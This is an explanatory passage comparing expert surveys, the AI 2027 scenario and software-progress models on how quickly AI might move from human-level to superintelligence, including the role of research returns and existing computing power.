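The surveys come closest to addressing the time from human-level to superhuman AI. Vincent Müller and Bostrom sent their questions to 549 people, and 170 replied. Many were attending conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI, and probably took the idea of superintelligence more seriously than most researchers did. Among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, the median chances of that transition were lower, at 5% within two years and 50% within thirty.

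AI Impacts' respondents considered a stricter starting point, an AI that already beats people at every task. Such an AI should have less far to go, yet they gave it a smaller chance of becoming vastly superhuman within thirty years. Their threshold for vastly superhuman was also higher, since it covered all professions instead of most. Neither survey measured what existing computers would contribute. Respondents could assume thirty years of new chips, and most of them answered before AI had done any noticeable share of AI research.

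AI 2027 is a detailed scenario in which an AI that outdoes people at programming arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives in December. That programming AI may still have poor judgement about research and know little about other professions, so some of the nine months come before human-level AI. The companies in the scenario also keep adding chips. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later built a simulation called the AI Futures Model, which follows a similar path from automated programming to superintelligence. The model also includes growth in computing power, so its results don't isolate the effect of the computers a firm already owns.

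Two forecasts do isolate that effect, one by Davidson and Houlden and the other by Chan and colleagues, but neither extends to superintelligence. The first stops after a set number of years' worth of progress. The second covers only the time until progress speeds up tenfold, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

In the simple model of software progress, AI would make only three to four years' worth of progress during those eighteen months, because most of the speed-up comes near the end. If superintelligence needed ten years' worth, the rest would take at most about eight more months, for a total of a little over two years.

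Their eighteen-month figure depends on *r*, the returns to software research, staying between 1.2 and 1.9, although one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates was just below 1. It also depends on the starting speed. If AI software first took six months to double in efficiency, the pace would rise tenfold in about 19 months with an *r* of 1.9, but in more than four years with an *r* of 1.2.

Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's models. Too little data, too little computing power for experiments, or long training runs could still hold these AI researchers back. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general.
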